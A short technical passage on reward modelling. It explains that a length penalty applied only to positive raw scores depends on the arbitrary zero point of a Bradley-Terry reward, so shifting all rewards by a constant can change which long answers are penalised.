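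The length penalty applies only to responses with a positive raw score. But the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every reward could subject long answers to a penalty that did not apply before. *Rufus-Air* warns that these scores share no common zero across datasets, but the penalty still depends on whatever zero the reward model learned.
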